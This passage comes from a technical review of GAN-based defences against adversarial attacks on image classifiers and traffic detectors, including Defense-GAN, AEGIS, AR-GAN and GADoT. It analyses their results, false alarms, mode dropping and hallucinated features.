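Their warning about a poor generator follows from the distance limit. If the generator reproduces real images badly, $\eta$ has to be large, and the search may pair images that differ by much more than any real attack could change. With a budget of 1.5 and an $\eta$ of 0.5, the two images may be 4 apart. With an $\eta$ of 3, they may be 9 apart, and one could really show the digit 4 and the other the digit 9. Training would still push the classifier to give both the same answer. Jalal and colleagues call such a classifier "overly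 defensive" and expect it to be less robust on real images.

A related problem in practice was that using too many generated pairs could make the classifier overfit to the generator's artefacts and end up guessing at random. They therefore used the pairs sparingly. Starting with an adversarially trained classifier, they made one small update on 50 generated pairs, ran five more passes of ordinary adversarial training, and repeated these two steps about ten times.

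On MNIST, the final classifier scored 96.26% under PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 1.5. The best competing method, a form of adversarial training called TRADES, scored 91.88%, and standard adversarial training scored 89.93%. The generator in this experiment was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into codes and rebuild them without a discriminator. The result supports searching a generative model's range, but it isn't direct evidence for GANs.

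This result also rests on PGD alone. When Jalal and colleagues raised the budget to 2.5, their classifier lost only about one point, while TRADES lost 22 and standard adversarial training lost 14. The small loss may reflect real robustness or PGD's difficulty in finding useful gradients. Zhao and colleagues' $L_2$ classifier withstood PGD but then failed against Carlini-Wagner, which is a reason to test with a second attack before accepting the figure.

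### Training on generated images

A GAN can also enlarge the training set by generating images that contain no attack. This helps only if the images are varied enough and correctly labelled.

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) replaced every ImageNet training image with one of the same class generated by BigGAN-deep, then a leading GAN. A classifier trained on these images correctly labelled 42.65% of real test photographs, compared with 73.09% for a classifier trained on real images.

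The average does not show that accuracy was zero for four of the 1,000 classes: balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula. For six others, including red fox and strawberry, accuracy was slightly higher than with real training images. Checking generated images from one class would therefore not reveal a failure in another.

Images that look better can make worse training data. BigGAN has a setting called truncation, which restricts the latent codes to a narrower range so that the images look better but vary less. At the strictest setting that Ravuri and Vinyals tried, the images got the highest Inception Score, a common measure of image quality, but a classifier trained on them labelled only 5.11% of real photographs correctly.

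Adding generated images to the real ones is less risky than replacing the real ones, but it brought almost no benefit in Ravuri and Vinyals's tests. Low-variety BigGAN images raised the classifier's top-5 accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, and images from other models lowered it. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses.

### How a wrong label moves the boundary

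Generated images need labels, and the labels can be wrong. A generator given the label 9 may produce an image that looks more like a 4, and a classifier that labels the images after they are generated also mislabels some.

The usual training loss is $J = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the assigned label. The derivative of this loss with respect to the label's score is $p_y - 1$. If the classifier already gives a correctly labelled 9 a probability of 0.99, the derivative has a magnitude of only 0.01. If the generator draws a clear 4 but labels it "9", and the classifier gives "9" a probability of 0.01, the magnitude is 0.99, which is 99 times as large. Training on this image raises its score for "9" and, because the same weights process all images, also raises the score for "9" on similar images. The decision boundary moves towards the 4s, and the classifier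 mislabels some real 4s near it as 9s.

An ambiguous image, halfway between a 4 and a 9, produces a push of 0.5. If the generator labels half of these images "4" and half "9", the pushes roughly cancel out, but if it labels them all "9", they move the classifier's boundary in one direction. Systematic errors are therefore more dangerous than the same number of random ones.

Adversarial training makes a wrong label more harmful because the classifier has to give that label to every point within the perturbation budget, not just to the image itself. Where the region around a mislabelled image overlaps with the region around a real one, the classifier has to give the same points two different labels.

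### From GAN images to diffusion images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, added generated images to adversarial training. They trained a generative model and an ordinary classifier $f$ on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, drew a million new images from the model and let $f$ label them. A second classifier, with weights $\theta$, then minimised

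$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta} J(x+\delta, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta} J(x+\delta, f(x))\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is any perturbation within the budget and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the real images.

Under certain conditions, generated data can provably replace all the real data used to train a robust classifier. The classifier that labels the generated data must be right on all realistic images. If the robust classifier has limited capacity, the generated distribution must also match the real one. With unlimited capacity, it is enough that every region of realistic images has some chance of appearing in the generated data and that the generator never produces adversarial examples for the labelling classifier. Mode dropping violates the requirement to cover every region.

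Gowal and colleagues compared several sources of extra images, using the same robust classifier at a budget of 8/255. They also found each generated image's nearest neighbour in a pool with equal numbers of training, test and generated images. Ideally, a third of the neighbours would be other generated images. A much higher share means the generated images are too similar to each other or too far from real ones.

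| Extra images | Robust accuracy | Nearest neighbour is also generated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.44% | – |
| Blurry random images | 55.37% | 99.65% |
| BigGAN | 55.99% | 70.22% |
| StyleGAN2 (a later GAN) | 58.17% | 44.65% |
| DDPM (a diffusion model) | 60.73% | 41.54% |

BigGAN's images were barely more useful than the blurry ones from a simple bell-curve model of each class's pixel values. StyleGAN2's images helped considerably more, so GAN images can be useful for this purpose. The diffusion model's images were more useful than either GAN's, even though StyleGAN2 scored better on the Fréchet Inception Distance, another standard measure of image quality.

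Diffusion images still improved robustness when a less accurate classifier labelled them. The usual labelling classifier was right on 95.68% of real test images. When Gowal and colleagues replaced it with one that was right on only 74.47%, the diffusion images still gave a robust accuracy of 58.15%, well above the result without extra data. Most of the wrong labels were probably scattered over many classes, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a generator that regularly confuses the same two classes.

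With a larger network and 100 million diffusion images, Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% robust accuracy, a record at the time that beat even classifiers trained with additional real photographs. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared three generative models and found that only images from the diffusion model prevented robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls as training continues. By 2021, diffusion models had thus overtaken GANs as a source of training images for robust classifiers.

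### Detecting attacks by reconstruction error

The distance that remains after Defense-GAN's search for the best code, $z^*$, can serve as a warning sign at no extra cost. The program rejects the input if

$$\|G(z^*) - x\|_2 \geq \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the defender chooses. Samangouei and colleagues proposed such a test for detecting attacks. The test relies on the closeness assumption.

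A detector can reject a clean image, which is a false alarm, or accept an attacked one, which is a miss. Suppose the distance from the generator's range is between 2 and 5 for clean digits and between 4 and 8 for attacked ones. A threshold just above 5 causes no false alarms but misses every attacked digit below it. A threshold of 4 catches every attack but rejects the clean digits between 4 and 5. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the defender needs a generator that separates the two groups better.

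The detector cannot catch small attacks on the images that the generator reproduces best. An attack of $L_2$ size 1 can raise an image's distance by at most 1, so a digit that starts at 2 cannot get past 3. If the search works properly, neither threshold will catch such an attack.

The threshold test raises false alarms on unusual clean images and on any kind of clean image that the generator does not produce. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), Defense-GAN can perform much worse if its GAN is badly trained. In the threshold test, bad training increases the distances for clean images, so the defender must either accept more false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more attacks.

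### Detecting attacks with a discriminator

The discriminator in GanDef can stay in place after training and reject images whose scores suggest an attack, a variant that Liu and colleagues call GanDef-Comb. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.6% to 73.6%, apparently because a detected attack counts as a success. Accuracy on clean images fell from 84.1% to 64.0%. The classifier was the same, so the whole drop came from the discriminator wrongly rejecting almost a quarter of the clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

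Liu and colleagues calculated that GanDef-Comb has the best overall accuracy only when more than 41.7% of inputs are adversarial, and few systems face nearly that many. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also weakens the protection. The attacks tested were designed to fool the classifier but not the discriminator.

A recent detector, from Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, has three stages:

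1. A discriminator sorts the image into one of six categories: clean, FGSM, PGD, patch, functional or geometric. Patch attacks alter one small region, functional attacks alter properties such as texture, and geometric attacks rotate, shift or stretch the image.
2. The program makes ten altered copies of the image, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and runs them through the classifier. It then computes five measures of how much the labels and internal features vary between copies. Attacked images tend to be less stable.
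3. A small network turns the five measures into an amount of evidence for each category. Its uncertainty is $u = K/S$, where $K$ is the number of categories and $S$ is the total evidence plus $K$. With no evidence, $u$ is 1. With a total of 54 units over six categories, it is 0.1. The system can reject images whose uncertainty is too high.

Boughdiri and colleagues tested AEGIS on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They report AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. AEGIS scored 96.1% for FGSM, 94.2% for PGD, 91.0% for patches, 89.4% for functional attacks and 88.3% for geometric ones. It scored 86.5% on a combination of PGD and geometric changes that it had not been trained on.

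The discriminator alone detected 89.6% of attacks and wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean images. Most systems receive far more clean images than attacked ones, so even a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 100 of 100,000 images were attacks, the discriminator would detect about 90 of them and reject about 3,800 clean images, so roughly 98% of its alarms would be false.

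The GAN's contribution is also unclear. Removing the discriminator lowered AUROC from 92.1% to 87.5%, but replacing the evidence-based network with a standard one lowered it more, to 85.8%. Although the design includes a generator, the discriminator learns from labelled examples of each attack, much as an ordinary classifier would. The published algorithm computes the discriminator's answer but doesn't use it in the final decision, which conflicts with the description of the discriminator as a filter. The evidence-based network was reportedly trained only on clean images, and the paper doesn't explain how it can then distinguish five types of attack.

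In the same comparison, Defense-GAN reached an AUROC of 90.2%, only 1.9 points below AEGIS, which is surprisingly high for a method that reconstructs even CIFAR-10 photographs poorly. Boughdiri and colleagues also tested attacks made on other classifiers, for which AUROC stayed between 88.2% and 91.2%. They did not report an attack designed to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time, so these figures only measure how well AEGIS recognises attacks that do not try to evade it.

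## Why do GANs keep appearing in defence studies?

Researchers have sound technical reasons to try GANs as defences, since some can learn without examples of attacks and many work alongside an existing classifier. Research habits also favour GANs, because testing on small datasets, comparing against a weak standard baseline and using attacks not designed to beat the defence can all make a new GAN look better than it is.

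### What the 2025 review counted

Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, reviewed research on GAN defences from January 2021 to August 2025. They searched five digital libraries for peer-reviewed papers that mentioned GANs, either "adversarial defense" or "adversarial attack", and a security term such as "intrusion detection" or "malware". They kept 173 of the 829 records the search returned and added 12 by following references, for a total of 185.

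Of the 173 papers, 19 came from 2021, 22 from 2022, 40 from 2023, 48 from 2024 and 44 from the first eight months of 2025. At that pace, 2025 would have ended with about 66, more than 2024, which Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues describe as the peak.

The review sorts the defences into three groups by function: generating extra examples of rare classes, adversarial training, and generating synthetic data that protects privacy. Only adversarial training deals directly with adversarial examples, so many of the 185 papers are probably not about defence in the sense used here. The most common types are conditional GANs, which generate data of a requested class, and Wasserstein GANs. The most common fields are network intrusion detection and malware analysis. The review doesn't give the number of studies in each group.

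Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues count 185 "primary studies", but 31 of these are surveys, and 38 are conference papers even though the stated rules exclude everything outside journals. They also cite the wrong source for some effect sizes. For a gain of 14–22% in intrusion detection accuracy, for example, they cite a paper on predicting genes linked to RNA methylation. The yearly counts are a rough guide to growth, but any effect size needs checking against its original study before use.

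### How common are GANs among all defences?

A search for GAN papers is not enough to answer this question. If the number of GAN defences doubled while the number of all defences tripled, GANs' share would fall by a third, but the review would still show rapid growth in GAN defences.

Some of that growth probably reflects the popularity of generative models in general. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, counted papers on Google Scholar from 2000 to 2020. The number of papers on generative models began to rise sharply in 2015, and the number combining them with security followed in 2017.

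Broader surveys give little indication of what share of defence studies use GANs. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) set out to categorise defences and match them to attacks and datasets, not to count how often researchers use each one. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) describes adversarial training as one of the most widely used defences for intrusion detection. Alatawi discusses eight studies of it and presents only one, GADoT, as GAN-based. Eight studies are too few to estimate a share, but they suggest that GANs are a minority choice even in a field where the 2025 review found many of them.

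### Technical reasons to use a GAN

Designs such as Defense-GAN, which train on ordinary images without labels, are attractive mainly because the defender may not need to know what the attack will look like. *AutoGAN* (2018) similarly argues for a defence that needs no attacked samples and no knowledge of the attack's type or size. In contrast, adversarial training and single-pass purifiers such as APE-GAN require the defender to choose an attack to train on.

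A purifier is also easy to add. An organisation that has bought a classifier, or spent months testing one, can put a generator in front of it without changing the classifier's weights. In practice, the defence and the classifier are often not fully separate. Samangouei and colleagues got better results on Fashion-MNIST when they retrained the classifier on reconstructions, and in *AutoGAN* the discriminator is also the classifier.

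In network security, GANs can supply examples of rare attacks. Suppose a training set has 100,000 normal connections and 50 from one kind of break-in. A classifier that labels everything "normal" is right 99.95% of the time but misses every break-in. A conditional GAN can generate more examples of the break-in, which gives that class more weight in training. In *Generative Adversarial Networks for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Alauthman, Aslam and colleagues list balancing classes this way among the main uses of GANs in the field, alongside generating attack traffic, improving robustness and detecting anomalies.

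Balancing the classes solves a different problem from adversarial attack, however. A detector that recognises ordinary break-ins well may still miss one that an attacker has disguised. A GAN trained on only 50 examples may also generate many near-copies of them, because so few examples give little information about how else the break-in could look.

### Research habits that favour GANs

Defense-GAN has become a standard baseline for new purifiers and detectors, including several described earlier. Its poor results on CIFAR-10 make it convenient to beat. Each paper that makes this comparison also adds to the literature on GANs.

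Testing on simple images such as MNIST digits also makes GAN defences look better than they are. Similarly, in network security, Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues criticise the field for relying on outdated datasets such as NSL-KDD and on attacks that do not adapt to the defence, and say that both inflate the results. Chizari et al. (2026), in *A Tri-Axis Systematic Literature Review of AI-Powered Cyber Defense*, found that research on AI-based cyber defence in general, not just on GANs, still relies heavily on NSL-KDD and two other public datasets.

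Standard attacks are also much easier to run than adaptive ones. Free software libraries include FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and a researcher can run them on a classifier with a few lines of code. An adaptive attack has to account for the particular GAN, so someone usually has to design it. A defence can therefore score well against many standard attacks before anyone has tested it with an attack designed for it.

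### AR-GAN: traffic signs

In *AR-GAN*, Salek, Mamun and Chowdhury (2024) adapted Defense-GAN to protect a traffic-sign classifier in self-driving cars. They noted that earlier GAN defences had used only benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and chose a dataset of real signs filmed from cars around San Diego.

The GAN limited how realistic the test could be. The full dataset covers 49 types of sign, but most have too few images to train a GAN. Salek and colleagues kept 805 stop signs and 757 speed limit signs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and merged all the speed limits into one class. The classifier therefore has only two classes, and confusing a 25 mph sign with a 65 mph sign does not count as an error.

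They trained several GANs on unattacked images, chose the best generator, and retrained the classifier on its reconstructions. For comparison, they tested simple image processing methods, including JPEG compression and Gaussian augmentation, which adds random noise. All the attacks in this table except Carlini-Wagner had a budget of 0.1.

| Defence | No attack | Black-box PGD | White-box FGSM | White-box Carlini-Wagner | White-box PGD |
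|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-GAN | 94.9% | 93.3% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 94.9% | 94.3% | 80.5% | 78.6% | 75.4% |
| JPEG compression | 99.7% | 99.7% | 75.4% | 61.7% | 58.5% |

AR-GAN clearly leads in the white-box columns. But, as with APE-GAN, "white-box" means full knowledge of the classifier, and Salek and colleagues describe no attack that takes the generator into account. The Carlini-Wagner attack also ran for at most ten iterations, which is very few for this method. The results suggest that reconstruction removes more of a perturbation aimed at the classifier than JPEG compression does.

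JPEG compression did better than AR-GAN both without an attack and under black-box attacks. The test set had about 312 images, so 94.9% accuracy means roughly 16 mistakes and 99.7% means one. The true gap may be wider, because Salek and colleagues used the test images to choose both the generator and the search settings, which tends to inflate AR-GAN's score.

The chosen search used 20 starts and 2,250 steps and took 0.6 seconds per image. Salek and colleagues consider this acceptable because human drivers take 0.5 to 2 seconds to recognise a sign. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in 0.6 seconds. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues nevertheless cite AR-GAN as a sign of GANs' potential for real-time defence, so a result from tests on two classes and non-adaptive attacks is now used to support GAN defences in general.

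Other work on traffic signs has moved towards guarantees. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) is motivated by the observation that adaptive attacks routinely break defences supported only by experiments. Its method masks parts of the image and checks whether the predicted label stays the same, which can prove that no sticker up to a given size would change the label. For 53.5–60.0% of images, the label was correct and the method could prove this. These figures are far below AR-GAN's scores, but a better attack cannot lower them. The guarantee covers only stickers, not small changes across the whole image.

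### GADoT: denial-of-service traffic

*GADoT* (Abdelaty, Scott-Hayward and colleagues, 2022) used a GAN to train a detector of denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a server with requests. The paper studied SYN floods, which send huge numbers of requests to open a connection, and HTTP floods, which send huge numbers of requests for web pages.

The detector, an existing neural network called LUCID, examines up to ten packets sent over one connection within ten seconds. It records 11 features of each packet in a row, including its arrival time, length and flags (on-off markers in the packet's header). If there are fewer than ten packets, it fills the remaining rows with zeros. An attacker can try to make these features look like those of ordinary traffic, for example by adding random delays.

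GADoT prepares the detector for such disguises as follows:

1. Train a Wasserstein GAN on harmless traffic only, and generate fake harmless samples.
2. Copy the training data. In every attack sample, replace one feature with values from the fake samples, and keep the label "attack".
3. Repeat this for each feature, and once more by filling the empty rows with generated packets.
4. Train the detector on the original and altered samples together, with some harmless samples duplicated to keep the classes balanced.

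Abdelaty and colleagues compared GADoT with two alternatives. One follows the same steps but takes the replacement values from real harmless traffic instead of a GAN. The other trains on FGSM examples. The table shows the share of attack samples that each detector missed.

| Change to the attack | Original detector | GADoT | Real values, no GAN | FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP flood: random delays | 61.5% | 1.8% | 16.6% | 31.2% |
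| HTTP flood: packets split up | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 20.2% |
| SYN flood: IP flag changed | 50.7% | 0.0% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| SYN flood: dummy packets added | 34.9% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 14.9% |

This study is stronger evidence than most because it includes a version without a GAN. The GAN helped a great deal against random delays and changed flags. Against split packets and dummy packets, most of the improvement came from mixing harmless values into the attack samples, and real traffic could supply those values almost as well as the GAN.

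GADoT also caused errors on undisguised traffic. For SYN floods, the detector still caught every attack, but its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 99.85% to 97.39%. False alarms rose from about 1.5 to 27 for every 1,000 attack samples detected. Abdelaty and colleagues describe the loss as slight, which is true of their test, but a network with far more harmless traffic than attacks would see many more false alarms for each attack detected. The HTTP detector's precision rose slightly.

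The simulated attackers knew which features detectors commonly use, but they had no access to LUCID and did not adjust their traffic after the retraining. The low miss rates therefore apply to these particular disguises, and GADoT had trained the detector on altered versions of the same features.

### When generated traffic could not exist

Any grid of pixel values is an image, but many combinations of traffic features describe packets that could never cross a network. Networks discard packets with invalid headers. Features also depend on each other and on what the attack does. A SYN flood, for instance, needs packets with the SYN flag set, because that flag requests a connection.

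Many studies ignore these limits by altering the extracted features directly. Abdelaty and colleagues criticise earlier work on defences for testing on samples altered this way without explaining how to turn them into real traffic. For their own tests, they used Scapy, a program for building network traffic, to alter actual packets while keeping the attacks working.

GADoT's training samples have no such guarantee. LUCID records both the length of a whole packet and the length of the TCP segment inside it. Since GADoT replaces one feature at a time, it can produce a 1,000-byte segment inside a 60-byte packet. The generator also outputs continuous numbers, so it can give a flag a value between on and off.

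Such samples may still be useful in training, because they discourage the detector from relying on a single feature. They may also explain why GADoT did so well against changed IP flags. Abdelaty and colleagues think the version without a GAN failed there because the attack used values missing from the real harmless traffic. A generator can produce values that its training data lacked, whether or not a real packet could have them.

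The label becomes wrong when a change removes the attack. Abdelaty and colleagues write that the flags of a SYN flood should stay fixed, but the features GADoT replaces include the TCP flags. If a generated value removes the SYN flag, the sample is still labelled "attack" although its packets would no longer request a connection. A detector trained on it learns to raise alarms on harmless traffic, which may explain some of GADoT's extra false alarms. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a generator produces a working attack labelled "harmless", the detector learns to let it through.

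Invalid samples also distort tests. A detector may miss a sample whose packets the network would have discarded anyway, so the test counts a failure that could not happen. It may also catch samples only because they are impossible, and then miss a real attack that obeys the rules. To rule out both errors, researchers must build real packets from the generated features, check in a test network that the attack still works, and extract the features again. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues list the need to ensure that generated attacks work as one of the technical problems still keeping these defences from practical use.

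## When does a GAN defence mislabel inputs that nobody attacked?

A GAN purifier mislabels an ordinary image when it changes something the classifier needs. A purifier that searches for a latent code, such as Defense-GAN, can stop at a poor match, lose fine detail or replace an object that its generator cannot draw. A single-pass purifier keeps more of the original image, but it can add or remove features. (Errors from synthetic training data arise differently, through a misplaced decision boundary.)

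### How many clean images does purification break?

In *Invert and Defend*, Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) put Defense-GAN in front of trained classifiers and measured accuracy on unattacked images from four datasets. They compared it with their own method, InvGAN, which adds an encoder network to estimate an image's latent code. The search for the code then starts from this estimate instead of from random codes.

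| Dataset | No defence | InvGAN | Defense-GAN | Images that Defense-GAN broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 99% | 98% | 1–2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 88% | 81% | 11–19% |
| CelebA | 97% | 93% | 89% | 8–11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 66% | 44% | 51–56% |

The last column is calculated from the averages because Lin and colleagues did not count the errors that the defence caused. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered accuracy by 51 points and left 56% of the images misclassified, so it caused errors on between 51% and 56% of all images.

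Defense-GAN's accuracy was 44% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 43% under FGSM and 44% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. These attacks targeted only the classifier and made almost no difference, so nearly all the errors came from the defence. Reporting only the Carlini-Wagner result would hide this, because the defence raised accuracy under that attack from 2% to 44%.

Small accuracy losses on easy data can also matter. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) reran Defense-GAN on MNIST with 200 steps and ten starts, and accuracy fell from 99.26% to 97.13%. Errors nearly quadrupled, from 74 to 287 per 10,000 digits.

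Purification can leave a classifier less accurate than it was under the attack alone. In Santhanam and Grnarova's tests on Fashion-MNIST, the undefended classifier labelled 50% of images correctly under the virtual adversary method, but only 32% after Defense-GAN had purified them. Defense-GAN therefore caused errors on at least 18% of all the images, each of which the classifier had labelled correctly despite the attack.

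Santhanam and Grnarova propose purifying only the images that a discriminator flags. This would leave most ordinary images unchanged, but their discriminator also gave low scores to some real CIFAR-10 photographs, which tended to contain patches and unnatural-looking artefacts. The defence would therefore still purify unusual images that nobody attacked, and these are probably among the hardest to reconstruct.

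### Incomplete search

Defense-GAN may fail to find a good code even when one exists. Samangouei and colleagues varied the number of random starts while keeping the search at 100 steps. They trained one version of a small classifier, Model F, on reconstructions and another on original images. The table shows each version's accuracy on unattacked images passed through Defense-GAN.

| Random starts | MNIST, trained on reconstructions | MNIST, trained on originals | Fashion-MNIST, trained on reconstructions | Fashion-MNIST, trained on originals |
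|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 64.4% | 84.3% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 80.8% | 89.9% | 77.9% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 67.3% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 95.6% | 91.0% | 81.9% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 97.5% | not reported | not reported |

Samangouei and colleagues give no score for Model F without the defence, so the table compares search settings and doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by adding Defense-GAN. Changing the number of starts doesn't change what the generator can produce, so the rise from 70.4% to 99.7% on MNIST shows that a single search often missed codes that would have given the right label.

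If every search had the same 29.6% chance of failing, and the program always kept a successful result when it had one, two starts would give 91% accuracy and five would give 99.8%. The actual figures were 86.2% and 95.2%, probably because searches fail much more often on some images than on others, or because the closest reconstruction is sometimes of the wrong digit.

The drop from 77.9% to 67.3% on Fashion-MNIST is odd, because extra starts can only improve the best match or leave it unchanged. A closer pixel match may have been harder to classify correctly, or the two experiments may have differed in some other way.

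Random starts also make the errors hard to reproduce. *Stochastic Substitute Training* notes that Defense-GAN can produce different outputs for the same input, so an image may get the right label on one run and the wrong one on the next. A defender who tests each image once may miss some that are at risk.

Larger generators make it harder to find the code that reproduces an image. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tried to recover the codes of images that a 15-layer GAN had itself produced. Each image had a code that reproduced it exactly, but gradient descent on the code found neither that code nor an accurate copy of the image. The same method works on five-layer generators. A defender who switches to a larger GAN to get better images may therefore need a better search method.

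An encoder helps by starting the search closer to a good code. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images from 44% to 66%. That was still 29 points below the classifier without the defence, so a poor starting point doesn't explain all the errors.

### Lost detail

A reconstruction can have the right overall shape and still lack the details that determine the label. A coat and a shirt, two Fashion-MNIST classes, may have almost the same outline and differ mainly in the collar and front. These details cover few pixels, so they contribute little to the squared distance that the search minimizes, and gradient descent tends to correct the large mismatches first.

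A longer search recovers some of the detail. With ten starts, the version of Model F trained on original Fashion-MNIST images correctly labelled 83.7% of reconstructions of clean images after 200 steps and 91.3% after 1,600. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 97.1% and 99.7%. Accuracy probably falls less for digits because their overall shape usually determines the label.

Pixel distance is also a poor guide to whether the classifier will label an image correctly. Lin and colleagues compared ways of reconstructing CIFAR-10 images with a simple GAN. Direct search gave a mean squared pixel error of 0.03, and a trained classifier labelled 44% of the reconstructions correctly. The encoder alone gave a higher error, 0.10, but the classifier labelled 59% correctly. The images from direct search matched the originals more closely in colour and brightness but looked less like the objects pictured.

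The loss can be visible. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) compared Defense-GAN with a pix2pix purifier on images whose attacks were too small to see. The researchers could not recognise the objects in Defense-GAN's reconstructions but easily recognised them in the pix2pix ones. Attacks that small are unlikely to have made the objects unrecognisable.

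Better generators reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2021) reconstructed photographs with StyleGAN2, using an encoder followed by 500 search steps, which took 30 to 45 seconds per image. The reconstructions still lost fine textures, ornate backgrounds and unusual poses. They also did not preserve the make and model of cars, so Chai and colleagues replaced the dataset's 196 classes with three broad types, including SUV and sedan.

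In the same study, classifiers tended to be less accurate on reconstructions than on originals, including on CIFAR-10, and performance on ImageNet fell substantially. A purifier may therefore be adequate for telling an SUV from a sedan but useless for identifying the car's model. Its suitability depends on how fine the distinctions between the labels are, as well as how realistic its images look.

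### Mode dropping

A longer search will not recover an image that the generator cannot produce. A GAN that fails to generate some kinds of data may still produce excellent images of the rest.

*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes two theoretical explanations. A discriminator of limited size cannot in general detect that some kinds of data are missing. Training may also behave as if it were minimising the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence,

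$$\mathrm{KL}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\left[\log \frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}\right],$$

which measures how far the generated distribution $p_g$ is from the real one. The average covers only images that the generator produces. A generator that omits a tenth of the data and copies the rest in the right proportions has a divergence of just $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11. One that sometimes produces an image with zero probability in the real data has an infinite divergence. It is therefore much safer for the generator to leave out a difficult object than to draw it badly.

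Bau and colleagues tested what GANs leave out. They ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences, and one trained on bedrooms produced too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

They then looked at individual photographs. Because searching for a latent code works badly in large generators, they searched for the input to the generator's later layers instead. These layers can produce everything the whole generator can, and more, so if they cannot reproduce a fence, the whole generator cannot either. The method reconstructed the GAN's own images almost perfectly, so objects missing from its reconstructions of real photographs were unlikely to be search failures.

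People and fences were missing entirely, rather than blurred or distorted. Rarity doesn't fully explain this, because the church GAN left out people even though they were more common than fountains in the training photographs. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) still cites this result, and *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) reports that a standard GAN had difficulty reconstructing most of the real images in its training set.

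Bau and colleagues did not feed their GANs' output to a classifier, but an example shows how a missing object could change a label. Suppose a generator trained on handwritten letters has learned to draw O but not Q. Given a Q, Defense-GAN looks for the closest image that the generator can produce. It returns an O, which differs from the Q only in the pixels of the tail, because any other letter would differ in far more. The classifier then receives a clean, typical O and confidently labels the Q as an O.

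A detector based on reconstruction error might also miss this, because its threshold has to allow for the generator's ordinary errors, and a distance of 3.5 may be well within them.

Something similar can happen with images from outside the GAN's training data. When Bau and colleagues used the bedroom GAN to reconstruct a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, the result looked like a bed with a white sheet. A purifier could likewise turn an object that the classifier can recognise into a different object that the generator can produce.

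The training method matters too. Bau and colleagues scored how much generated images of bedrooms differ from real ones. StyleGAN scored 23, Progressive GAN 85 and WGAN-GP 428, while two samples of real photographs score about 6 against each other. Defense-GAN uses the WGAN-GP training method, but on much smaller and simpler images, where it may omit less.

### Invented content

A generator that takes an image as input can also add or remove features. The clearest evidence comes from medical imaging. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained GANs to convert one type of brain MRI scan (Flair) into another (T1). Nobody attacked the scans and the GANs were not purifiers, so the experiment did not test a defence.

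One of the GANs was a CycleGAN, which learns from two unpaired sets of images. Half of the Flair scans showed a tumour. Cohen and colleagues trained 11 versions, raising the share of T1 scans with tumours from 0% to 100%. They then converted 300 new scans and used a classifier to check the results for tumours.

The classifier found tumours in a larger share of the converted scans as the share of T1 training scans with tumours rose. The version trained only on healthy T1 scans removed tumours, and the version trained only on T1 scans with tumours added them to healthy brains. The classifier was only 80% accurate, so individual results are unreliable, but the trend across the 11 versions is clear. The published images also show that tumours were added and removed.

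This happens because the discriminator scores images higher when they look like typical T1 scans. If no T1 scan in the training set has a tumour, removing the tumour makes the converted image look more typical. CycleGAN also requires that a second generator can recover the original scan, but this doesn't guarantee a correct conversion.

GAN purifiers such as APE-GAN and the one by Zhang and colleagues should be less prone to this error because they train on matched pairs of attacked and clean images. Cohen and colleagues also tested a GAN trained on matched pairs, and the classifier's findings were more stable than with CycleGAN. But the GAN's pixel errors still changed with the share of tumours, so matched pairs did not remove the bias completely.

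A network trained only to reduce pixel errors, without a discriminator, showed the least bias, but it still failed on scans with tumours when its training set had none. A purifier trained at a clinic that sees few tumours could have the same problem at a cancer hospital.

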